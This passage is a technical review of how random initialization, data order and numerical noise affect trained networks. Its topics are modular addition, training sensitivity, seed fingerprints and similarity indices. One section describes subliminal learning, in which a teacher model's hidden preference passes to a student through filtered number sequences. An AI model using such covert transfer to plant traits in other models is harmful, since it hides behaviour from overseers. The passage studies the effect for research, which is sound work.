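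A unit's direction turns at a speed proportional to its output weight divided by the length of its input weights. With the values Wang used, this makes one unit initially turn about 65,000 times as fast as the others. Once that unit has fitted the target, almost no error remains to turn the rest, so they never catch up. The proof assumes normally distributed inputs, a single target feature and an imbalance far larger than ordinary initialization produces. But it shows that two starting points that differ only in how their units are labelled can lead to networks that differ in more than labelling.

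### Frequencies competing inside each unit

Researchers can follow the whole process, from random weights to finished algorithm, in networks that learn modular addition. The task is to add two numbers and keep the remainder after division by $p$. With $p=23$, it works like a clock with 23 hours, so 15 + 10 = 2. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a network with one hidden layer of 512 ReLU units on all 529 possible pairs of numbers. They averaged the loss over all the pairs, so the order of the examples had no effect.

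Each unit has one input weight $\theta[j]$ for every number from 0 to 22, and one output weight $\xi[j]$ for every possible answer. Given $x$ and $y$, it computes $\mathrm{relu}(\theta[x]+\theta[y])$ and adds $\xi[j]$ times that activation to the score of answer $j$. The weights start out random. After training, both lists trace cosine waves:

$$\theta[j]=\alpha\cos\!\Big(\frac{2\pi k}{23}j+\phi\Big),\qquad \xi[j]=\beta\cos\!\Big(\frac{2\pi k}{23}j+\psi\Big).$$

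These waves are called Fourier features. The frequency $k$ is the number of full waves that fit into the 23 numbers. The phases $\phi$ and $\psi$ shift the waves sideways and satisfy $\psi=2\phi$. There are only 11 frequencies, because $k$ and $23-k$ trace the same waves at whole numbers. Each unit uses one frequency, and the 512 units together cover all 11.

The doubled phase is what makes addition work. It's easiest to see if the relu is replaced by squaring, and He and colleagues found that their trained network still answered every question correctly after that replacement. With $\omega=2\pi k/23$,

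$$\big(\cos(\omega x+\phi)+\cos(\omega y+\phi)\big)^2=2\cos^2\!\Big(\frac{\omega(x-y)}{2}\Big)\Big[1+\cos\big(\omega(x+y)+2\phi\big)\Big].$$

The right side contains the sum $x+y$, with the phase $2\phi$. Multiplying by an output wave that also has phase $2\phi$ produces a term $\cos(\omega(x+y-j))$, which is largest when $j$ is the correct answer. The multiplication also produces unwanted terms that depend on $\phi$, but these cancel if the units with the same frequency have phases spread evenly around the circle.

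A single wave is only slightly higher at the right answer than at some of the wrong ones. The 11 waves add up to 11 at the right answer and −½ everywhere else. The $\cos^2$ factor adds false peaks at $2x$ and $2y$, but they are only half as high as the correct one. To see how much the number of frequencies matters, He and colleagues constructed predictors with 128 units and fixed weight sizes. The loss was 1.64 with one frequency, 0.029 with four, and about $10^{-14}$ with all 11.

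The starting weights of a unit contain all 11 frequencies at once, since any list of 23 numbers is a sum of such waves plus a constant. For each frequency, call the magnitudes in the two layers $\alpha$ and $\beta$, and let $D=2\phi-\psi$ be the phase misalignment. He and colleagues derive approximate equations for small initial weights and squared activations:

$$\frac{d\alpha}{dt}\approx 2p\,\alpha\beta\cos D,\qquad \frac{d\beta}{dt}\approx p\,\alpha^2\cos D,\qquad \frac{dD}{dt}\approx-p\Big(4\beta-\frac{\alpha^2}{\beta}\Big)\sin D.$$

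The magnitudes grow at a rate roughly proportional to the square of their size, as in the illustration above, but misaligned phases slow this growth. If the phases are more than 90 degrees out of alignment, $\cos D$ is negative and the frequency's magnitudes shrink until the phases come within 90 degrees of each other. Better alignment speeds up growth, and larger magnitudes speed up alignment.

No term in these equations connects one frequency to another, so each evolves independently. A frequency comes to dominate if it starts with large magnitudes and a small misalignment. He and colleagues prove that if all frequencies start with equal magnitudes, the one with the smallest misalignment comes to dominate with high probability when $p$ is large.

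Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, reach a similar conclusion by deriving the waves from the statistics of the training data, without assuming in advance that waves are what to look for. In their simplified equations, each frequency has a time at which its size would become infinite. That time depends on the unit's initial weights, and the frequency with the earliest time dominates. Weight decay limits how long a unit has to grow. In their experiments, most units didn't grow in time and shrank towards zero, and the few that grew were strongly concentrated on one frequency.

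### What changes between runs and what recurs

The task doesn't favour any frequency. Multiplying every number by 2, modulo 23, keeps all the sums correct, because $2x+2y=2(x+y)$, but turns a wave of frequency 3 into one of frequency 6. Since 23 is prime, for any two frequencies, some multiplier turns one into the other. Independent random weights are just as likely after this renumbering as before it. By the same reasoning as for the fur unit, each of the 11 frequencies has an equal chance of winning in a given unit.

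A network with 512 units has an average of about 47 units per frequency. If the units settle on their frequencies independently, as they do in the analysis for small initial weights, the chance that any frequency is missing is below $10^{-20}$. With only 20 units, one or two would usually be missing. A follow-up, *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026), proves for squared activations that almost every random start leads each unit to a single frequency, and that these frequencies are spread uniformly. It extends parts of the result to larger groups than modular addition.

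So the frequency and phase of unit 212 depend on the random initialization, while the cosine waves, the doubled phase and the coverage of all 11 frequencies are shared across runs. He et al. report that the waves appeared in every run with random initialization, and that their findings held for other values of $p$ as long as the network was wide enough.

Two such runs still aren't exact relabellings of each other. One might have 44 units with frequency 3 and the other 51, with different phases, so no one-to-one pairing can be perfect. The two sets of units can still span the same space. In the version with squaring, all units of one frequency are combinations of the same three functions, so three units with suitably different phases can reproduce any other unit of that frequency. Li and colleagues reported the same pattern in their image classifiers, which shared subspaces without having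 matching units.

### When only a few frequencies survive

Another modular-addition network, studied in *Survival of the Fittest Representation* (Ding, Guo and colleagues, 2024), behaves quite differently. It represents each number with an embedding, a trainable list of 128 values that the rest of the network takes as input. During training, the embeddings form circles in this 128-dimensional space, one for each frequency that survives. With $p=59$, only three to five of the 29 possible frequencies survived.

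| | He and colleagues | Ding and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers | 0 to 22 | 0 to 58 |
| Input weights | Separate for each of 512 units | One shared embedding |
| Hidden layers | One, with 512 units | Two, with 100 units each |
| Training data | All sums | 80 percent of the sums |
| Frequencies at the end | All 11 | 3 to 5 of 29 |

The shared embedding is probably a large part of the reason. In the wide single-layer network, frequencies compete separately in each of the 512 units, so a frequency that loses in one unit can win in another. In the other network, all units read the same embedding, so there is only one competition, and strong weight decay removes whatever the rest of the network doesn't use. The two experiments also differ in several other ways, so comparing them can't isolate the cause. Ding and colleagues varied their own design one factor at a time and found that more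 frequencies survived with a larger embedding and fewer survived with stronger weight decay. With no weight decay, every frequency survived, but the network failed to generalize.

To test how much the initial embedding decides, researchers trained 50 networks from each of 10 random embeddings, with new random weights elsewhere and a new data split each time. The correlation between a frequency's initial strength and how often it survived was 0.85. When they strengthened one frequency by hand before training, it survived nearly every time, and when they weakened it enough, it rarely did. This is causal evidence that the initial weights affect which frequencies survive. But the initial embedding doesn't determine the outcome alone, because the same embedding led to different survivors in different runs. Some frequencies recovered after starting at almost zero.

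A classifier that used each frequency's initial strength and early growth predicted survival with 83.8% accuracy. But only three to five of the 29 frequencies survived, so predicting that none would survive would be right 83% to 90% of the time. Unless the researchers balanced the numbers of surviving and non-surviving frequencies, the classifier's accuracy is weak evidence that these measurements predict survival.

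In these smaller networks, the random start affects which frequencies the network uses as well as which unit does which job. If each network kept four of the 29 frequencies and every set of four were equally likely, two networks would have no frequency in common about half the time. No reordering of units or other relabelling of the weights could line up such a pair. Both networks would still add by going around circles, so they would use the same algorithm with different features.

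Capacity also depends on more than the size of the network. Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, trained networks on addition modulo 31 and estimated how many of the 256 units in the first layer took part in the solution. Their measure is

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\big(\sum_j a_j\big)^2}{\sum_j a_j^2},$$

where $a_j$ is the length of unit $j$'s output weights. It equals 256 if all the lengths are the same and 1 if only one unit has any output. Ordinary training with Adam gave about 154. The researchers then changed one thing, rescaling the gradients so that every unit received an equally strong learning signal, and the number rose to 254. The networks used the same Fourier algorithm in both cases, and the number varied little between seeds. With 2,048 units the gap was far larger, 332 against 2,046. A wide layer may therefore have much less usable room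 than its size suggests, and how much it has can be a shared property of all runs that use one training method.

### A prediction about contingent structure

These results suggest that the task determines which features are useful, the random start determines which of several about equally good features a network learns, and spare capacity lets it learn more of them at once. If so, small networks should differ in which features they have, while sufficiently large ones should have nearly the same features and differ mainly in which units hold them. According to Bürgin and colleagues, a layer often learns essentially the same features in every run, and the initialization determines which unit learns each one.

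The idea of a menu also has some support outside modular arithmetic. *Context Staircase* (Yao, Hang and Xu, 2026) predicts which patterns will appear in a network's embeddings from the statistics of the training data. In an ordinary addition task, the embeddings of the numbers first lined up in numerical order and later split into odd and even. Both patterns were already present in the data statistics. Their order of appearance depended on small initial weights, which suppress the more complicated statistics early in training.

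The prediction also implies that chance should matter less when some features are more useful than others. In modular addition, the frequencies are equivalent, so a tiny initial lead can decide between them. Useful features of photographs or text are rarely so evenly matched. If one feature grows at a rate of $1.2\,a^2$ and another at $a^2$, the first wins even if it starts at 1.0 and the second starts at 1.1. A feature that reduces the loss much more than its alternatives should therefore appear in nearly every run, and differences between runs should be concentrated among features of similar value.

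It is uncertain how far this carries over to large models. The equations for the race treat units as independent, which is valid only when the initial weights are small. *Revenge of Monosemanticity* (2026) uses the same simplification to prove that units specialize from random starts. With larger initial weights, units influence each other from the beginning or may hardly change at all. Modular addition is also easier to analyze because all the features units could learn are known in advance, which isn't true of language or images. The detailed analyses cover only networks with one hidden layer. In a deeper network, the features available to one layer depend on what earlier layers have learned, so a random difference near the input could change what every later layer can learn.

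## Initial weights, data order and numerical noise

A small lead by some units early in training can determine which features a network learns. Initial weights, data order and rounding errors can all create such leads, so comparing two runs from different seeds doesn't show how much of the difference comes from the initial weights.

### Changing a single weight

Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, removed all the randomness from training and then put back one small change by hand. Their procedure has four steps:

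1. Train a network for some number of steps.
2. Make two copies and add a small change to the weights of one.
3. Train both copies to the end on the same batches, with the same image crops and flips and with deterministic arithmetic.
4. Compare the two final networks, mainly by the loss barrier between them.

The copies differ only in the change made in step 2, so that change must cause any difference at the end. The researchers used two kinds of change. One followed the gradient of an extra batch, as if the copy had taken one more training step. The other was random noise, drawn the same way as the initial weights. They measured the size of each change relative to the initial weights.

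Their main network was ResNet-20, a small image classifier, which they trained on CIFAR-10. At the very start of training, a change 0.01% as large as the initial weights led to a large barrier, and so did a change to a single weight. When they made the same changes after 0.5% of training, the barriers were much lower, even though the learning rate was still warming up, as it did for the first 2% of training. Halfway through, only changes about 10% as large as the initial weights left any barrier.

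The title refers to chaos theory, in which small differences grow exponentially. The comparison is loose, because neither the distance between the two copies nor the barrier grew exponentially during training. Kwok and colleagues do not establish what causes the growth.

The small change might only have altered which unit performs which function. To check, the researchers applied the weight matching of Ainsworth and colleagues to the final networks, but it didn't lower the barriers. A failed search is weak evidence by itself, as the Pythia models showed, but weight matching usually removes part of the barrier even between networks with unrelated initial weights. The activations in the last part of the network also differed more when the barrier was higher, which relabelling the weights of earlier layers couldn't explain. So the two copies probably differ in what they compute.

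The training method affects how sensitive a network is. A longer warm-up, larger batches and a wide, shallow design all made ResNets more stable, while Adam and weight decay made them less so. Combining the wide design with the longer warm-up helped further, but a change at the very start of training still produced a barrier.

Pretrained networks were orders of magnitude more stable than networks trained from random weights. When the researchers trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 and then fine-tuned it (continued its training) on CIFAR-10, small changes at the start of fine-tuning had much less effect than at the start of training from random weights, especially if the CIFAR-100 training had run to completion. The benefit of pretraining was less consistent in language models. On two of five tasks, BERT models were most sensitive after the longest pretraining, and an OLMo model fine-tuned on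 maths problems also became less stable with more pretraining.

### Repeating a run from its own seed

Kwok and colleagues could isolate the effect of one weight only because their arithmetic was deterministic. On an ordinary graphics processor, rounding differences would have made the copies diverge from the first steps onward, when training is most sensitive to small changes.

In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) compared which requests billion-weight models refused after the same safety training. The correlation between models' refusals was 0.985 for copies of one pretraining run and 0.814 for runs with different seeds. It was barely higher than 0.814 for a run and its repetition from the same seed.

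If two runs with different initial weights end up different, we can attribute the difference to the initial weights only to the extent that it exceeds the difference between runs that start from the same weights.

### Traces that survive training

Even when extreme sensitivity makes a trained network's final state unpredictable, the network could still carry some mark of its initial weights. Similarly, the final order of a badly shuffled deck depends on every detail of the shuffle, but the deck still contains short runs of cards from the original order.

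Li, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Are Born Biased*, looked for such a mark, starting with untrained transformers. They fed random sequences of tokens to a small GPT-2 with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. One token was the top prediction 58.5 times as often as in a random baseline, whereas an unbiased model's top predictions would have been spread roughly evenly over the vocabulary. The most frequently predicted token depended on the seed. In a model with 1.2 billion weights, it was token 23,062 for one seed at every sequence length they tried, and token 20,694 for another.

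The preference comes from the nonlinear functions in the MLPs. Relu, for instance, never outputs a negative number, so every unit's average activation is positive. The next weight matrix maps these averages to a fixed vector that is part of its output for every input. A single relu layer raises the expected cosine between the vectors for two unrelated random inputs from 0 to $1/\pi$, about 0.32. Attention strengthens the effect, because averaging over many tokens cancels what is particular to each one and keeps what they share. The final vectors therefore all share a component in one direction, which depends on the random weights, and the preferred token is usually the one whose output weights are closest to that direction.

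To find out whether training erases this bias, the researchers designed a test called SeedPrint. It feeds the same random inputs to two models and selects the final-layer coordinates with the highest average values in both. For each of these coordinates, it correlates the two models' values across the inputs, then checks whether the correlations are higher than those between two tables of random numbers.

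SeedPrint trained four models from different seeds on the same 10 billion or so tokens of web text, in the same order. Its test matched each trained model to its own initial weights and found no match in the four mismatched pairs it was given. This is good evidence that a trace of the initial weights survives training, even when models share the same data and data order.

However, the correlations were small, and their range overlapped with that of unrelated models. The test also looks specifically at coordinates where an initial bias is likely to show, so it provides little evidence about whether the features the network relies on depend on the initial weights. Ten billion tokens is also a short training run by current standards. SeedPrint did link the much larger LLaMA-2-7B to models fine-tuned from it, but those models started from its trained weights, which could explain the match.

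A model's text can also reveal which training run it came from. Suzuki, Ri and Takase (2025), in *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models*, trained billion-weight models on the same 100 billion tokens. They then had three models at a time continue the opening characters of many web pages, and used a classifier to identify which one wrote each text. Random guessing would be right 33.3% of the time. When the models differed only in their initial weights, a classifier that used word frequencies was right 38.0% of the time, and a stronger one built on a pretrained transformer was right 39.9% of the time. When the data order differed as well, the figures were 44.5% and 46.1%. The word-frequency classifier was more accurate when only the data order differed than when only the initial weights did.

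The researchers extended some of the runs to a trillion tokens, and the models became harder to tell apart as training went on, whether they differed in initial weights or in data order.

These results show that the three runs ended up writing slightly differently, but not that the initial weights left a recognizable mark. Training is so sensitive that changing one weight might have been enough to make the texts distinguishable. SeedPrint is more informative here because it matches a trained model to its own starting weights.

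### When the scale of the initial weights stops mattering

The overall scale of the initial weights can affect the trained network even if the particular random values don't. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (Das, Beneventano and colleagues, 2026) varied this scale 25-fold in ResNets trained on CIFAR-10 and measured the gap in test accuracy between the best and worst scales for each training method. The table gives the results for a nine-layer ResNet trained with batches of 128 images.

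| Training method | Spread in test accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Gradient descent, low learning rate, 300 passes through the data | 26.5 |
| The same for 5,000 passes | about 26 |
| Learning rate ten times as high, 300 passes | 23.8 |
| The same, with strong weight decay | 0.3 |
| Adam, low learning rate | 4.3 |
| Standard well-tuned recipe | 0.0 |

With the low learning rate, every network got more than 99.5% of the training images right, yet test accuracy ranged from 85.0% for the smallest initial weights to 58.6% for the largest. Fitting the training data therefore didn't remove the influence of the initial weights' scale, and training for many more passes didn't help.

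A network with two weights shows why. Let its output be $abx$, and let training take very small steps. The gradients for $a$ and $b$ share a factor $g$, so

$$\frac{da}{dt}=-gb,\qquad \frac{db}{dt}=-ga,\qquad \frac{d}{dt}\big(a^2-b^2\big)=-2gab+2gab=0.$$

The difference $a^2-b^2$ keeps its initial value however long training lasts. Weight decay of strength $\lambda$ adds $-\lambda a$ and $-\lambda b$ to their rates of change, so the difference shrinks in proportion to $e^{-2\lambda t}$. Larger steps on noisy batches and Adam's rescaling of the gradients also prevent the difference from staying exactly constant.

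Das and colleagues therefore measure time by how much of this correction has built up. For weight decay, the measure is $\lambda$ times the sum of the learning rates used so far. The spread was still 17.4 points when this measure reached about 0.94, but had fallen below one point by 4.7. They offer these measures as a way to organize the results, since the proofs cover only simple linear networks.

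The experiment doesn't measure the effect of the particular random draw, because the researchers averaged over ten seeds at each scale. Removing the influence of scale also doesn't make separate runs more alike. Adam and weight decay removed that influence here, but in Kwok and colleagues' experiments they made networks more sensitive to small changes at the start of training.

### Subliminal learning

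Subliminal learning offers a different kind of evidence, because it seems to depend on two models having the same starting weights. Cloud, Le and colleagues, who named the effect, gave one language model (the teacher) a preference, for example for owls, and had it continue number sequences. They filtered out anything that referred to the preference, then fine-tuned a second model (the student) on the numbers. When they asked the student about animals afterwards, it also preferred owls. According to *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), the effect is most consistent when teacher and student derive from the same model. Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models with independent initial weights.

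*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) analyses a version of the effect that appears in small image classifiers. The network has ten outputs for the ten handwritten digits and a few extra outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher trains on labelled digits using only the digit outputs, but the extra outputs also change because they depend on the same hidden layers. A student with the teacher's initial weights then trains to reproduce only the extra outputs, and only on images of random noise. Afterwards, it classifies digits far better than chance. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) repeated this with six extra outputs, and the student usually came close to the teacher's accuracy.

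### Why the student's first step doesn't point away from the teacher

Zhang and Chen restate the theorem with which Cloud and colleagues explained this. Let $\theta_0$ be the shared starting weights and $\theta_0+\Delta$ the teacher's weights after training. Let $z(\theta)$ list all the outputs that the student has to match, and let $J$ be the matrix of their derivatives with respect to the weights at $\theta_0$. If the teacher hasn't moved far, its outputs have changed by

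$$z(\theta_0+\Delta)-z(\theta_0)\approx J\Delta.$$

The student starts at $\theta_0$ and minimizes half the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's. Its first gradient step is

$$\delta=\eta J^\top\big(z(\theta_0+\Delta)-z(\theta_0)\big)\approx\eta J^\top J\Delta,$$

and the inner product of this step with the teacher's own movement is

$$\delta^\top\Delta\approx\eta\,\lVert J\Delta\rVert^2\ge 0.$$

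The angle between the student's step and the teacher's step $\Delta$ is therefore at most 90 degrees, whatever inputs the student trains on. Suppose also that the teacher acquired its trait in one small gradient step on some loss $L$, so that $\Delta=-\varepsilon\nabla L(\theta_0)$. The student's step then changes its own value of $L$ by about $-(\eta/\varepsilon)\lVert J\Delta\rVert^2$. This is never positive, so the student gets better at the trait, or at least no worse, without training on it.

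Now let the student start from other weights, where the matrix of derivatives is $J'$. Even if its initial outputs happen to equal the teacher's, the inner product becomes

$$\delta^\top\Delta\approx\eta\,(J'\Delta)^\top(J\Delta),$$

which can be negative. Take one output and two weights, with $J=(1,1)$ and a teacher that has moved by $\Delta=(1,0)$, so that its output has risen by 1. A student with the same start steps along (1, 1), and the inner product is positive. A student with $J'=(-1,1)$ has to raise its output by the same amount, but it does so by stepping along (−1, 1), and the inner product is negative. In practice the initial outputs differ too, so the first step also has to close a gap that has nothing to do with the trait.

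The theorem requires the student and teacher to start as the same network, but their units can be in different orders. A student that starts from a reordered copy of the teacher's initial weights $\theta_0$ remains a reordered copy of the student that starts from $\theta_0$ itself, so the trait transfers equally well.

The guarantee covers only the first step, and the inner product can be zero. Zhang and Chen trained a teacher to confuse trousers with sandals and had students match only its outputs for digits. Simple layered networks picked up part of the confusion, but small convolutional networks, a common design for images, picked up essentially none. In the version with extra outputs, students did worse again once the teacher had moved too far from the shared initial weights $\theta_0$, because the derivatives there no longer described its outputs well.

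*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) found that subliminal learning in language models is typically absent when all the weights can change freely. It appears when the training method restricts how the weights can change or penalizes large changes. So sharing initial weights makes transfer possible, but is a poor predictor of how strong it will be.

### Transfer between separate pretraining runs

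For language models, the "start" in the theorem is the pretrained model that both teacher and student come from. Two pretraining runs with the same random initial weights but different data orders don't share a start in this sense, because their weights have moved apart by the time the teacher acquires its preference. The theorem doesn't cover such a pair, so if sharing initial weights still helps, some effect of those weights must have lasted through pretraining.

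Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested this with Pythia and OLMo models. They fine-tuned teacher models to prefer an animal, used the teachers to generate number sequences, and trained student models on those sequences, with many different training settings. As controls, they trained other students on numbers from models without an induced preference. The table gives the share of student runs that ended with a stronger preference for the animal than every control. Chance alone would rarely have put this share above 5% for Pythia.

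| What teacher and student share | Pythia | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| The same pretrained model | 97% | 86% |
| Initial weights only | 47% | 37% |
| Data order (Pythia) or collection of texts (OLMo) only | 16% | 48% |
| Neither | 19% | 37% |

In Pythia, sharing initial weights more than doubled the success rate compared with sharing neither the weights nor the data order, while sharing the data order made no clear difference. This suggests that the initial weights still affected how the models responded to the numbers after all of pretraining. Using the same pretrained model had a much larger effect. Among successful runs, it typically raised the probability of the animal by 35 percentage points, compared with 6 points when only the initial weights were the same.

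The OLMo models don't show this pattern. Sharing the training texts gave 48%, while sharing the initial weights gave 37%, the same as sharing neither. The two families aren't fully comparable, because the training data differed in content for OLMo but only in order for Pythia.

The Pythia row for shared data order also depends on few models. The PolyPythias release includes models that are supposed to differ only in their initial weights, but Tang and colleagues found that these models did not use different initialization seeds and had to train two new models. Any earlier study that used the released models to isolate the effect of initialization has the same problem.

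The advantage of the same start also depends on how the student trains. Tang and colleagues tried a second method, in which the student writes the text itself and learns to match the teacher's probabilities for each next token. With this method, the preference transferred in all four conditions, and pairs from the same pretrained model had no consistent advantage.

Separate models may be able to pass on a preference partly because it shows up in simple statistics. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's sequences with random numbers, keeping only how often the teacher had started a sequence with each number. Pythia students still acquired 40% to 92% of the original effect, and OLMo students 5% to 36%. If pretraining on similar text gives models similar associations with particular numbers, transfer doesn't require shared starting weights. It also fits this explanation that when teacher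 and student came from the same Pythia checkpoint, transfer was weak early in pretraining and rose sharply later, even though each pair always had the same starting weights.

Other results show less transfer between different base models. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher that was good at counting letters passed some of this ability to a student from the same base model through answers to unrelated questions. A student from another base model scored 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for its control. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) proposes that a student needs the same internal links between a trait and its side effects as the teacher, which could explain both outcomes. If similar training data don't produce these links, only similar starting weights can supply them. The data may produce some of the links behind the animal preferences of small Pythia and OLMo models.

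### What initialization can be said to decide

To say that initialization decides some property of a network can mean that changing the initial weights changes the property. When changing a single weight can lead training to a different result, initialization in this sense decides almost any structure that could have turned out differently. But the first batches and the rounding errors decide it just as much.

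In a stricter sense, initialization decides a property only if the same initial weights always produce it. The modular-addition network of He and colleagues comes close to this standard, because almost nothing else in its training was random. An ordinary training run doesn't meet it if repeating the run from the same seed can produce a noticeably different network.

A more useful question is how far the initial weights shift the odds. For a property that we can express as a number $Y$, the answer is a share of variance:

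$$S=\frac{\mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb E[Y\mid\theta_0]\big)}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}.$$

The inner average is taken over many training runs that start from the same $\theta_0$ but have different data orders and numerical noise. The initial weights determine the property if $S$ is 1, and knowing them doesn't help predict it if $S$ is 0. $S$ can be 0 even if altering a single initial weight changes the property in each run, because the average over runs can stay the same.

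By this standard, the influence of the initial weights depends on the property being measured. In the modular-addition networks of Ding and colleagues, a frequency's initial strength predicted well how often it survived across repeated runs, so the initial weights considerably affected which frequencies survived. The small correlations in SeedPrint suggest that the initial weights have much less influence on the final layer of a trained transformer. Estimating $S$ requires several runs from each of several initializations. Yang and Park's 278-run study includes this crossed design. With only one run per initialization, an experiment can estimate the total variance but not the part that comes from the initial weights.

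In the ResNet experiments, small changes had much less effect after the first 0.5% of training, so the weights at that point should predict the final network far better than the initial weights do. By then, the weights reflect the first batches and any rounding errors as well as the random start. Events early in training, rather than the initialization, may therefore determine much of the difference between such runs.

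## Similarity indices: measuring whether two layers encode the same thing

To find out how strongly the initial weights affect a layer, we need a number that measures how much that layer differs between two training runs. We feed the same $n$ inputs to both networks and record the layer's representation as a matrix $X$ for one network and $Y$ for the other. Each matrix has one row per input and one column per unit. The rows match across the two matrices, but the columns don't, so subtracting one matrix from the other wouldn't measure how much the layers differ.

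A similarity index is a formula that turns the two matrices into one number. Its designer must first decide which changes to a layer should not affect the score. Reordering the units clearly shouldn't affect it, but it's debatable whether making one unit three times as active should. Indices that treat this rescaling differently measure different kinds of similarity.

### The main indices

All the formulas below assume that each column's average has been subtracted first.

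Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) compares weighted sums of units. The first step is to find the weighted sum of $X$'s units and the weighted sum of $Y$'s units that correlate most strongly across the inputs. The next step finds the best pair among sums that are uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and so on until the smaller layer, with $p$ units, has no more to offer:

$$\rho_i=\max_{w_i,\,v_i}\ \mathrm{corr}(Xw_i,\;Yv_i),\qquad \text{score}=\frac1p\sum_{i=1}^{p}\rho_i .$$

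Some researchers average the squared correlations $\rho_i^2$ instead. Applying an invertible linear map to either layer leaves the score unchanged, because the same weighted sums of neurons are still available. CCA therefore measures how closely the spans of the two layers' neuron activations agree.

Two variants give less weight to faint directions, which may be mostly noise. SVCCA (singular vector CCA) first reduces each layer to its strongest principal components, the directions in which the activations vary most, keeping enough of them to cover, say, 99% of the variance. PWCCA (projection-weighted CCA) keeps everything but replaces the plain average with

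$$\frac{\sum_i\alpha_i\rho_i}{\sum_i\alpha_i},\qquad \alpha_i=\sum_j\big|\langle Xw_i,\,x_j\rangle\big|,$$

where $x_j$ is the $j$-th column of $X$, so a weighted sum counts for more if it resembles many of the layer's units.

Linear centred kernel alignment, or linear CKA, starts from the inputs instead of the units. The matrix $XX^\top$ contains the inner product of the activations for every pair of inputs, which is large when both inputs drive the layer in the same way. The units' numbering doesn't appear in it, so we can compare it with $YY^\top$ entry by entry. Linear CKA is the cosine similarity of the two matrices, written out as long lists:

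$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\langle XX^\top,\,YY^\top\rangle}{\lVert XX^\top\rVert_F\,\lVert YY^\top\rVert_F}=\frac{\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Representational similarity analysis (RSA), an older method from neuroscience, correlates the two layers' tables of dissimilarities between inputs in much the same way.

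The orthogonal Procrustes distance is what remains after rotating or reflecting one layer to bring it as close as possible to the other:

$$\min_{Q^\top Q=I}\lVert Y-XQ\rVert_F^2=\lVert X\rVert_F^2+\lVert Y\rVert_F^2-2\lVert X^\top Y\rVert_* ,$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_*$ is the sum of a matrix's singular values. Researchers usually scale both layers to $\lVert X\rVert_F=\lVert Y\rVert_F=1$ beforehand. The result then runs from 0 for layers that differ only by a rotation to 2 for layers with nothing in common.

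Nearest-neighbour overlap uses even less of the geometry. For each input $i$, list the $k$ inputs whose activations lie closest to it in each layer, and call the lists $N_X(i)$ and $N_Y(i)$. The Jaccard version of the index is

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_X(i)\cap N_Y(i)|}{|N_X(i)\cup N_Y(i)|}.$$

Some similarity indices are hybrids, such as one that computes CKA only over pairs of inputs that are near neighbours in both layers. *RL's Razor* (2025) gives its formula.

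### A worked example

Suppose a layer has two units whose activations on four inputs are (1.5, 1.5, −1.5, −1.5) and (0.5, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5). The units are uncorrelated, and their activation vectors have lengths 3 and 1. Plotted with one unit on each axis, the inputs are the corners of a rectangle 3 wide and 1 high. A second layer has the same two units, except that the first unit's activations are a third as large. Both vectors now have length 1, and the inputs are the corners of a square.

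CCA gives 1, because each unit correlates perfectly with its rescaled copy. For linear CKA, $Y^\top X$ has 3 and 1 on its diagonal, $X^\top X$ has 9 and 1, and $Y^\top Y$ has 1 and 1, so

$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{9+1}{\sqrt{82}\,\sqrt{2}}=\frac{10}{\sqrt{164}}\approx0.78.$$

If the second layer is a rotation of the rectangle instead, both indices give 1.

| Index | Changes that leave the score alone | Rectangle and square | Rectangle and its rotation |
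|---|---|---|---|
| CCA | Any invertible linear map | 1 | 1 |
| SVCCA | The same, if the retained directions stay the same | 1 | 1 |
| PWCCA | Overall scale | 1 | 1 |
| Linear CKA | Rotation, reflection, overall scale | 0.78 | 1 |
| Procrustes distance (normalized) | Rotation, reflection, overall scale | 0.21 | 0 |
| Nearest-neighbour overlap | Anything that keeps the same neighbours | Tie | 1 |

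PWCCA gives 1 in both cases only because every correlation is perfect, so the weights make no difference.

With $k=1$, nearest-neighbour overlap is not well defined for the square because each corner has two equally close neighbours. If the second layer is instead 1.1 wide and 1 high, every corner has the same nearest neighbour as in the original rectangle, so the overlap is 1. If it is 1 wide and 1.1 high, no corner does, and the overlap is 0. Linear CKA changes much less, from 0.84 in the first case to 0.72 in the second.

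One argument for CCA's answer is that, with ReLU units, the rectangle and the square can belong to two networks that compute exactly the same function, because the rescaling symmetry turns one layer into the other.

Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, the paper that introduced CKA for comparing networks, argue for the other answer. They point out that gradient descent learns along strong directions first, and that networks from different initializations develop similar strong directions, so the sizes carry information. They also show exactly where the two indices part ways. Let $u_i$ and $v_j$ be the principal components of the two layers, each written as a pattern over the inputs and scaled to length 1, and let $\lambda_i$ and $\mu_j$ be the amounts of variance they account for. Then

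$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{\sum_{i,j}\lambda_i\,\mu_j\,\langle u_i,v_j\rangle^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j\mu_j^2}},\qquad \frac1p\sum_i\rho_i^2=\frac1p\sum_{i,j}\langle u_i,v_j\rangle^2 .$$

CKA and CCA use the same sum over pairs of components, except that CKA weights each pair by the components' variances, while CCA weights all pairs equally.

### The dispute over seeds

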